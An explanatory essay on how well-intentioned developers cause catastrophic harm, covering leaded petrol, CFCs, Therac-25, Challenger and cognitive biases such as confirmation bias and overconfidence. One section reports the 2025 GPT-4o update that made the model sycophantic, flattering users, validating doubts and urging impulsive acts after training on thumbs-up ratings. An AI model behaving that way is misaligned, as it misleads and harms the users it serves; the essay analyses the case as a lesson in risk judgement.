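# How well-intentioned technology developers cause catastrophic harm: biased judgement and organisational failure

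## Good intentions and unforeseen harm: the basic ideas

Technology developers sometimes cause catastrophic harm without meaning to. Research on how this happens draws on sociology, psychology and safety engineering. It deals partly with errors of judgement that lead capable people to underestimate the dangers of their own work, and partly with how organisations lose or discount warnings that some of their members already have. The evidence comes mainly from accident inquiries, company archives and laboratory experiments. The best-known cases include industrial chemicals, two space shuttles and an airliner.

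Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors in the 1920s, developed two of the chemicals: leaded petrol and the first commercial chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that later damaged the ozone layer. Nobody foresaw that damage, but several people warned about leaded petrol, the first of them before it went on sale.

### Two products of one chemist

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases that could kill people when they leaked. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the Frigidaire brand, asked Midgley to find a replacement. His superior, Charles Kettering, recalled in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*, that the new gas had to be non-flammable, non-toxic and non-irritating. It also had to be cheap. Within hours, Midgley's team identified compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon as candidates. *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes* (Steven Johnson,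 2023) describes how Midgley breathed in the gas at a chemists' meeting in 1930 and blew out a candle with it. By 1935 manufacturers had sold eight million refrigerators that used it.

The harm came from the same property that made the gas safe in a kitchen. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground and barely dissolve in water, so nothing removes them from the lower atmosphere. They drift upwards for years until, above about 20 kilometres, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed what would happen next:

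Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, emerges unchanged from the second reaction and goes on to destroy another. Because the gases last for 40 to 150 years, the damage would continue long after production stopped. Midgley could not have worked this out in 1928. Johnson points out that large-scale measurement of the ozone layer had begun only two years earlier, and the instrument that first detected CFCs in the open air dates from the late 1950s.

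Leaded petrol, by contrast, went on sale despite an early warning about its dangers. Midgley's team had found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", the premature, violent burning of fuel that wasted power and rattled cars. (Johnson dates the discovery to December 1921; Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, a history based on government archives, puts it in 1922.) In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of a serious menace to public health, because he expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. One senior official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on data from industry. The Surgeon General then wrote to the chairman of DuPont, which was to manufacture the additive, and Midgley replied. He admitted that the companies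 had no experimental data but said they were confident that the average street would stay free of detectable lead. Sales of leaded petrol began about a month later.

In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a New Jersey plant making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, died and 35 more fell severely ill. New York City and several states banned fuel containing it, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record the physician Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, telling the meeting that lead was a slow, cumulative poison without striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even under medical supervision, and asked how anyone could supervise a whole country. She asked for a substitute, and said that Britain had replaced a poisonous aircraft varnish during the war,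 in 1917, after 12 deaths. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. He argued that fears about tetraethyl lead did not justify giving it up without proof.

According to the *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), the conference asked for a committee of experts to give an answer by 1 January 1926 "if possible". In the time available, the committee examined 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds at the time for a ban, but warned that wider use over a longer period might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect. It urged the government to keep investigating. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the government never did, and scientists paid by Ethyl carried out the later studies.

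The United States issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how the rule was drafted. By 1973, leaded petrol had harmed people all over the world. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* concludes that it caused lower intelligence and behavioural problems in millions of children, and premature deaths among millions of adults.

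CFCs were only partly a repeat of the error made with lead, although the same review describes them as one. In both cases a company spread a chemical across the world before anyone understood its long-term effects. But General Motors could have learned a good deal about lead by paying for independent studies in 1922, whereas no test available in 1930 would have revealed the ozone problem. The cases became more alike after 1974, when CFC makers had a specific warning and resisted it for years.

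### Merton's five sources of surprise

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the first systematic account of such failures in a 1936 essay, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He asked why deliberate action so often has results the actor did not expect, and gave five reasons.

Ignorance is the simplest cause. The relevant knowledge does not exist, or nobody can get it in time, as with CFCs. Error means misreading a situation or choosing the wrong response, including repeating what worked before when circumstances have changed. At the 1925 conference Francis Patterson, an industrial physician, argued that experience with storage batteries and other lead trades would show how to use leaded petrol just as safely. But his experience came from workplaces, where an employer can enforce precautions, and nobody could do that for people breathing the air on a city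 street.

Merton's third reason, the "imperious immediacy of interest", describes someone who wants the immediate result so badly that they do not consider what else may follow. General Motors put leaded petrol on sale weeks after Midgley conceded there were no data. Basic values can have the same effect when people feel that duty requires an action whatever the consequences. Merton had in mind the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth and so weakened its own austerity. Howard expressed a similar sense of duty when he told the conference that his companies could not in good conscience abandon the additive.

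Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Marx forecast growing misery among workers, and Merton thought the forecast had helped to spur the labour organising that proved it wrong. In another case, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFC production at a constant rate would destroy half the ozone layer by 2050. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Warnings are therefore hard to judge afterwards, because a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm.

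Merton's list only classifies the reasons, so an investigator cannot use it to determine how much each one contributed in a given case. The reasons also overlap. For example, a strong interest in an outcome can keep people ignorant.

### Unintended and unanticipated

Merton chose the word "unanticipated" in 1936, but in later work he used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing, and most social scientists followed him. The two words should be kept distinct. An unanticipated consequence is an outcome of deliberate action that the actor did not foresee. An unintended consequence is one that the actor did not aim at, whether or not they foresaw it. Unanticipated consequences are therefore a subset of unintended ones. Many unintended consequences are anticipated, such as the side effects that a doctor expects and judges worth accepting when she prescribes a drug.

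Policymakers sometimes foresee harms that are later described as unintended. China's one-child policy left the country with far fewer girls than boys. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had foreseen this and had kept researchers from discussing it, though scholars often call it an unintended consequence. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, made a similar argument about Vietnam. He showed that advisers had told successive American presidents in detail what their decisions would lead to, contrary to the popular account that the presidents became trapped in the war gradually and unwittingly.

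Calling such results "unintended" lets decision-makers off lightly if it suggests that nobody foresaw them. We need to explain either why nobody foresaw the outcome or why somebody who did went ahead anyway, for reasons that might be respectable (every alternative looked worse) or not. In an organisation, we also have to ask who foresaw it. In 1922 Clark anticipated lead dust in the streets, but it is much harder to say whether Midgley did.

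### Slow build-up and late control

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters in which somebody had the relevant information. In a 1976 article and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he examined official inquiries into British accidents and concluded that most of the accidents were failures of foresight. In his account, an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards, and with rules based on those beliefs. Before a disaster there is what Turner called an incubation period, when warning signs build up but are missed or misread because they do not fit the beliefs. Eventually an event, often a small one, makes the mismatch impossible to ignore. The disaster follows, then rescue, and then a revision of the beliefs and rules.

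One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The tip had slipped before, and local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. The inquiry blamed "not villains but decent men".

Turner also described why people miss the warning signs. Insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders, information is split among people who don't share it, and a visible "decoy" problem draws attention away from a less visible one. Leaded petrol fits this last pattern well. After the deaths of 1924, Midgley and his colleagues talked about discipline among plant workers, and the experts later examined drivers and garage hands, but the people most at risk in the long run were children slowly accumulating lead. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson foresaw this incubation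 in a speech of April 1925, which *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reproduces in part. He predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

Turner's method is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because he read inquiries by people who already knew the outcome, which makes warning signs easier to pick out. His account also explains little about CFCs before the 1970s, when there were no warning signs to misread.

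In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when its harmful effects are still unknown. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, remains even for people who interpret all the available evidence correctly. CFCs fit this pattern closely. A ban in 1930 would have cost little, but nobody had a reason for one. By 1972, factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main gases.

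Leaded petrol fits this pattern only partly. The additive did become hard to control. Johnson finds that within a decade of the 1926 decision it was in 90 percent of American petrol. But in May 1925 sales had stopped, the industry was small, and experts had described the danger. Regulators lacked proof, and they had decided that opponents of the additive had to supply it. Henderson thought makers should have to prove such a substance harmless before anyone could introduce it for general use.

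### The amoral calculator and the honest mistake

Many people explain disasters of this kind by greed. In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Kagan and the political scientist John Scholz used the term "amoral calculator" for a firm or manager that knows the danger, weighs it against the profit and goes ahead. Someone who makes an honest mistake either does not know the danger or has considered it in good faith and misjudged it. The two can look identical from outside, because both cases end with a dangerous product and a statement that it was safe. However, they call for different remedies, since heavier penalties may deter a calculator but will do little to change the behaviour of someone who sincerely believes there is no danger.

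Evidence about intentions must come from what people knew, wrote and did before the outcome was clear, and private letters are better evidence than testimony. Rosner and Markowitz discovered that Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* supporting leaded petrol's "complete safety" while he was a consultant to Ethyl. In May 1925 he told a government colleague privately that he could agree with a critic who wanted lead kept away from the public, but that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Hayhurst had seen the risk and accepted it for the sake of progress, so his was neither an honest mistake about the facts nor quite a calculation of profit.

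How a developer handles research can also suggest whether it is acting in good faith. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes, and by August 1924 Ethyl had obtained the right to approve the results before publication. Kettering said he kept the work quiet because he feared misleading headlines, and an honest man might well have had that fear. It is harder to excuse the company's research director, who assured the American Medical Association in July 1924 that the findings would be favourable, while the study was unfinished and still being kept from the press. Henderson also complained that the industry had approached him and other independent scientists in 1922, then stopped pursuing the matter when they asked to work without restrictions. A company representative replied that it had gone to the Bureau and Columbia University instead.

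According to Johnson, Midgley and Kettering both knew that ethanol reduced knock, and nobody could patent ethanol. Executives nevertheless claimed that there was no alternative to tetraethyl lead, which *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false. This is the strongest evidence of calculation in the case. Midgley's own conduct, however, suggests that he was not coolly weighing the danger. In 1924, less than two years after taking leave to recover from lead poisoning, he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters.

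The evidence supports an honest mistake in the case of CFCs, whose developers had a documented aim of safety, ran tests that matched the known hazards, and ignored no warnings. It does not support the same conclusion about leaded petrol, although nothing in the archives suggests that anyone wished to poison the public. Much of what went wrong with leaded petrol was neither calculated nor entirely innocent, and researchers have named several of the processes involved. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. Production pressure is the influence of schedules, budgets and competitors on decisions about safety. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who rejected the amoral calculator as an explanation of the 1986 Challenger accident, added two more terms. Normalisation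 of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own safety expectations as normal because no disaster has followed. Structural secrecy is the loss of safety information through division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules, without anyone meaning to hide it.

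## How builders misjudge the risks of their own work

Developers can persuade themselves that a dangerous product is safe without lying to anybody. The error builds up in stages. They tend to look for the dangers they already have in mind, and they run tests they expect the product to pass. They accept good results quickly but look hard for flaws in bad ones, and they end up more certain than their track record justifies. Psychologists have studied each stage in the laboratory, mostly with students. The best-documented engineering case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

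### Looking for evidence that fits

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to neglect evidence that might refute it. The British psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated it in 1960 with his 2-4-6 task. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing their own triplets. He told them whether each one fitted, and they could try as many as they liked before announcing an answer. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would typically try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times and confidently announce that rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the actual rule but not the suspected one.

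Only 21 percent of Wason's participants found the rule. Success rates in replications are usually around 20 percent, according to *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a survey by an American AI risk researcher.

Psychologists disagree about why people tend to test their ideas on cases they expect to fit. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this is often a sensible strategy and need not come from a wish to be right. It fails when the true rule is broader than the suspected one, because every test then comes back positive. Safety engineers who think that only broken parts cause accidents can easily end up in this position. They will study what happens when parts break and learn nothing about accidents that happen while every part is working.

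### Welcome and unwelcome findings

Participants in Wason's experiment had no reason to care what the rule was, but developers usually care a great deal whether their product is safe, which makes them prone to motivated reasoning. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, when people like a conclusion they ask whether the evidence allows them to believe it, and when they dislike it they ask whether the evidence forces them to.

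Charles Taber and Milton Lodge ran two experiments, which Yudkowsky summarises, in which they gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students with strong views rated the arguments on their own side more favourably, even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective. They also spent more time and effort attacking opposing arguments, and chose to read sources that agreed with them when they could. Students who knew more about politics were more biased, because they had more material for counter-arguments. If the same is true of engineers, expertise may help them explain away an unwelcome test result.

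Later work supports part of this. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments and found that both liberals and conservatives judged information more favourably when it suited their politics. Taber and Lodge's other finding, that reading a balanced set of arguments pushed people further apart, looks weaker. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for such a backlash in three survey experiments and found none. People seem to scrutinise unwelcome evidence more harshly, but it does not usually make them more extreme.

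Auditors are closer to the position of developers, because they have a professional relationship with the company they are judging. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors assessed the same ambiguous accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for a different firm that did business with the company. The first group was about 30 percent more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, even though the client was imaginary and nobody stood to lose any business. In related experiments, the researchers paid students for accurate private estimates, and the estimates still favoured the client, which suggests that the students believed them. The 30 percent figure comes from one hypothetical exercise with a single sample, so it is a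 poor guide to the size of the effect among developers.

### How sure people are

Overconfidence has perhaps the broadest experimental support of these biases. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities, such as US egg production, by giving a range they were 98 percent sure contained the answer. About 20 in 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed 34 experiments and found the same pattern overall.

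Experts are overconfident too. Yudkowsky cites a 1976 study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that they believed had a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. Very long odds are especially unreliable. In another study, when people put the odds that they were right at a million to one or higher, they were right only 90 percent of the time.

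People are also too optimistic about their own plans, a tendency called the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they expected to submit their theses, and when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could. On average, the students finished 22 days later than they expected and seven days later than their worst-case date. In a later study, only 45 percent met a deadline they had been 99 percent sure of meeting.

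Estimating the safety of a complicated system brings a further difficulty, because the system may have many ways to fail. Suppose there are seven independent faults, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

or slightly more than half. People tend to guess too low in such cases, because each fault on its own looks unlikely.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In X-ray mode, an electron current about 100 times stronger struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer,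 the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software developed by a single programmer.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters. In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. They considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. Without justifying either figure, they put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at one in 250 million.

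On 3 June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not. Still later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 rads in a typical treatment.

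In July the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly during a treatment while its display read "no dose". The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. An AECL technician later put the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of three switches that sensed the turntable's position, and redesigned the system so that a single switch failure could no longer give the computer a wrong position. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration, AECL admitted it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably software, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident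 that investigators attributed to a software error.

Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have reached its figure by combining the chance of a switch failing, typically about one in 100,000, with the other interlocks. A calculation like that covers only accidents that the switches cause. Suppose the switches had accounted for 90 percent of the original risk and software for the other 10 percent. Cutting the switch risk by a factor of 100,000 would leave

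0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

of the original risk, which is a tenfold improvement. If software accounted for all of it, the new switch design would have made no difference. AECL could claim a factor of 100,000 only if it was almost certain that there was no other cause, and it was not even certain of this one.

The claim nevertheless reassured people. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip. The hospital staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, its technical support supervisor replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury. He gave two pages of technical reasons and said there had apparently been no similar cases. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later said the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed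 improvement in safety.

In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt what seemed to be an electric shock during treatment. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the problem. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault. An outside engineering firm found none, so the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second patient, and both men later died.

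The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. On both occasions she had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made during that time. When it did, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. AECL's engineers reproduced the fault only after Hager told them to type fast. The fault was very close to the "wrong mode" event that the 1983 analysts had rated at one in 250 million, and it happened with every part of the hardware working.

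A different software fault led to another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The next month, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatments, and AECL eventually added hardware interlocks. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL's analysts also began treating any combination of software faults as a single event, and if software started an accident, they assumed it would do nothing to limit the damage.

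It is hard to tell how much of this was sincere. Leveson and Turner had little access to AECL's internal records, so we know what the company claimed in its letters but not what its staff believed. The company could have issued the same denials out of fear of lawsuits. Hager said that AECL staff told him in March 1986 that they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had investigated the Hamilton case months earlier. Biased reading of evidence does not explain that very well; either the staff he spoke to had not heard about Hamilton or they were concealing it. The 1983 analysis, though, seems most likely to have been an honest mistake, because AECL made it before there were any accidents to deny.

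Other organisations have trusted such numbers, as AECL did. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read reports about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision-makers that the accident could not occur. They often kept believing the assessment after an accident had proved it wrong. Her sample contains only failures, so we cannot use it to estimate how often such assessments are right.

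### The GPT-4o update

AECL had few measurements of how its software behaved, but OpenAI had many and still missed a serious fault in GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. An update released on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to launch the update. During training, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

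Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no launch test for it, so it had to weigh the good results against what it called the testers' "subjective flags". It decided to launch, and later said this was "the wrong call".

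The user trial was a weak check for this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. Both a more helpful model and a merely more flattering one would have scored well, so a positive result could not separate the two explanations, as in Wason's task. The testers' unease was the best evidence OpenAI had for telling them apart. In an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

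This looks like motivated reasoning, since OpenAI discounted the unwelcome evidence while accepting the welcome evidence. But it might have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that proved harmless. If testers had complained about most of those updates, it made sense to give their complaints little weight. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to defend, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

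### Biases about catastrophic risks

In a 2008 survey for people who assess risks to all of humanity, Yudkowsky argued that if humans destroy the world, it will probably be by mistake. He covered ten biases or groups of biases, including confirmation bias and overconfidence. Others affect how people judge very large or unfamiliar risks. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and there are no examples of human extinction to recall. They also respond weakly to scale. In one study, people offered to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, and only $88 to save 200,000.

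The affect heuristic, judging something by an overall good or bad feeling about it, is probably more relevant to developers. When Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information that made a technology such as nuclear power seem more beneficial, people also judged it less risky, although the information did not mention risk. The effect was stronger under time pressure. Yudkowsky admits to the same error. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and did not worry about it at all. He changed his mind only after working through the problems in detail.

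*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) extended the list and applied it to AI developers, safety researchers, policymakers and the public. One of its additions is the ostrich effect, or avoiding bad news, which might lead developers to ignore signs that a project is less safe than they expected. Another is the illusion of control. Research on financial traders suggests that stress and competition make it worse, so developers racing to release a product may overestimate how predictable their system is. These are still hypotheses about developers, because Roy-Stang and Davies chose biases that seemed relevant and proposed experiments to test whether they apply.

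*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* makes the narrower argument that, without a mature science of alignment, a team may interpret its experiments by intuition and overestimate how well its system is aligned with human survival. That may be right, but in the GPT-4o case the experts' intuition was a better guide than the measurements.

### What a fair test would need

A long enough list of biases can explain any decision after the fact. Critics can blame overconfidence if a company releases a risky product, or fear caused by vivid stories about disasters if it holds the product back. Roy-Stang and Davies say that the ease of recalling examples could make people either overestimate or underestimate the dangers of AI. They note that researchers have named more than 200 biases, that some are the same bias under different names, and that nobody has worked out how they all relate. They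 also warn that some well-known findings are in dispute, including the claim that willpower runs down with use.

Yudkowsky warned that any uncomfortable truth will look like the product of some bias, so critics should show that a person has the facts wrong before they speculate about that person's psychology. The case against AECL meets this standard. AECL left software faults out of its analysis, gave no basis for its probabilities and claimed a huge improvement from fixing a cause it had not confirmed. Anyone with the documents could have pointed out these errors in 1985, without knowing about the later accidents. The case against OpenAI's launch decision depends more on knowing how the launch turned out.

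People judge a decision quite differently when they know its outcome. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood was too unlikely to require precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made almost no difference.

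A fair test of whether developers are biased would have to rule this out. Researchers would state in advance which bias they expected and in which direction, and they would include decisions that turned out well as well as false alarms. People who did not know the outcomes would judge whether each decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. To separate bias from ignorance, researchers could copy the auditor experiment by giving AI developers identical test results and asking how serious the problems were. They would tell a randomly chosen half that the results came from their own company's model, and the rest that they came from a competitor's. If developers consistently judged the results more leniently when they thought the model was their own company's, missing information could not explain the difference.

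To test whether developers are overconfident, researchers have to compare many predictions with what happened, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Developers could instead predict more frequent events, such as how many serious faults users will report in the first month after a launch. Good predictions about such faults would be only indirect evidence that the same people can judge the chance of a disaster.

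## How past success and past investment strengthen a wrong judgement

Experience can make a developer who underestimates a danger underestimate it even more. When a risky decision turns out well by luck, the people who made it may take the result as a sign that they were right, feel safer and take a bigger risk next time. When a course of action is failing, people may put more into it because they have already invested in it or are responsible for it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. The evidence that lucky escapes make people bolder is fairly good. The evidence for escalation of commitment is more mixed, and some of the behaviour called that is sensible.

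### Lucky escapes

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, the management researchers Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. The manager had skipped some checks under time pressure. Some participants read that the mission succeeded. Others read that a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because it happened to be at a good angle to the sun. A third group read that the angle was bad and the mission failed.

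The manager made the same decisions in every version, and the near miss and the failure differed only in the position of the sun. Participants still rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers this way will promote some of them for being lucky, and it will not investigate a flaw that a near miss has exposed.

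Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Students operated a simulated rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive it through dust storms that could wreck its wheels. In one version, described in the paper's electronic companion, all the students saw the same failure data, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Students who had the near-miss information were more willing to take the risk.

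That might have been reasonable, because a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its designers thought. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fit well. The students felt less danger, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers suggest that people work out probabilities by applying rules but sense danger through associations, and that a near miss leaves a pleasant association. If so, an engineer could quote the correct failure rate and still act as though it were much lower.

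The way people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to later risks. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". After a hurricane, a resident who hears only that no house on the street was damaged will probably feel safer, but may feel less safe on hearing that a falling tree crushed an empty car next door. Both accounts can be true, so whoever writes up an incident can influence the next decision without misreporting anything.

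Expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect. A 2011 study by the same three researchers, summarised in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, found it among professional risk experts as well as the public. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, calls the research "unequivocal", which is too strong. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents in 1996, after Hurricane Bertha had missed the state, and found that unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in decisions about the next storm, Fran. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents saw less risk after the fire but planned more precautions. Planning a precaution is easier than taking one, but the result shows that people can feel safer without becoming more careless. Most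 of the supporting experiments also come from one small group of collaborators and use imagined hazards.

### What 24 safe flights could show

It is reasonable to learn from success, but a mistake to learn too much from it. For the space shuttle, we can calculate how much confidence its past success justified. The shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on the 25th, in January 1986. Within NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

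If each flight carried the same risk, independently of the others, the probability of 24 safe flights under each estimate was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

0.99999²⁴ ≈ 0.9998

Dividing the second number by the first gives about 1.27, so the record favoured the optimistic estimate only by that factor. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely before the first launch should, after 24 launches over five years, have raised the probability of the optimistic one slightly, from 50 to about 56 percent.

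We can also ask how dangerous the shuttle could have been without making such a record surprising. Statisticians often use the risk at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, which they call the 95 percent upper bound. Here it is the value of p for which

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

or about 12 percent. The flight record on its own could not even rule out a risk of 1 in 10 at this standard. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100, NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss, and to bring it down to 1 in 100,000 it would have needed about 300,000.

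A single failure is far more informative than a run of successes. Challenger was lost after 24 safe flights, a record nearly 800 times more probable if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 than if it was 1 in 100,000. The shuttle flew 135 missions in total and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

These calculations assume a constant risk, but the real risk surely changed as engineers fixed some parts and others wore out. A run of successes is therefore harder to interpret, because early flights may be a poor guide to later ones. Developers of any new technology face the same difficulty when they change the product between releases.

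### Feynman's appendix

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers gave higher estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle, while management gave very low ones. He pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

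Engineers disagreed among themselves, as well as with management, about the main engines, which had not caused the accident. NASA's management put the chance of an engine failure ending a mission at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who reported to those managers, put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer advising NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Their estimate was closer to management's than to that of Marshall's engineers, as one would expect if people misjudge the risks of their own work.

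Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' history. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant one surprise in 500 engine-flights, not counting the known problems that nobody had solved.

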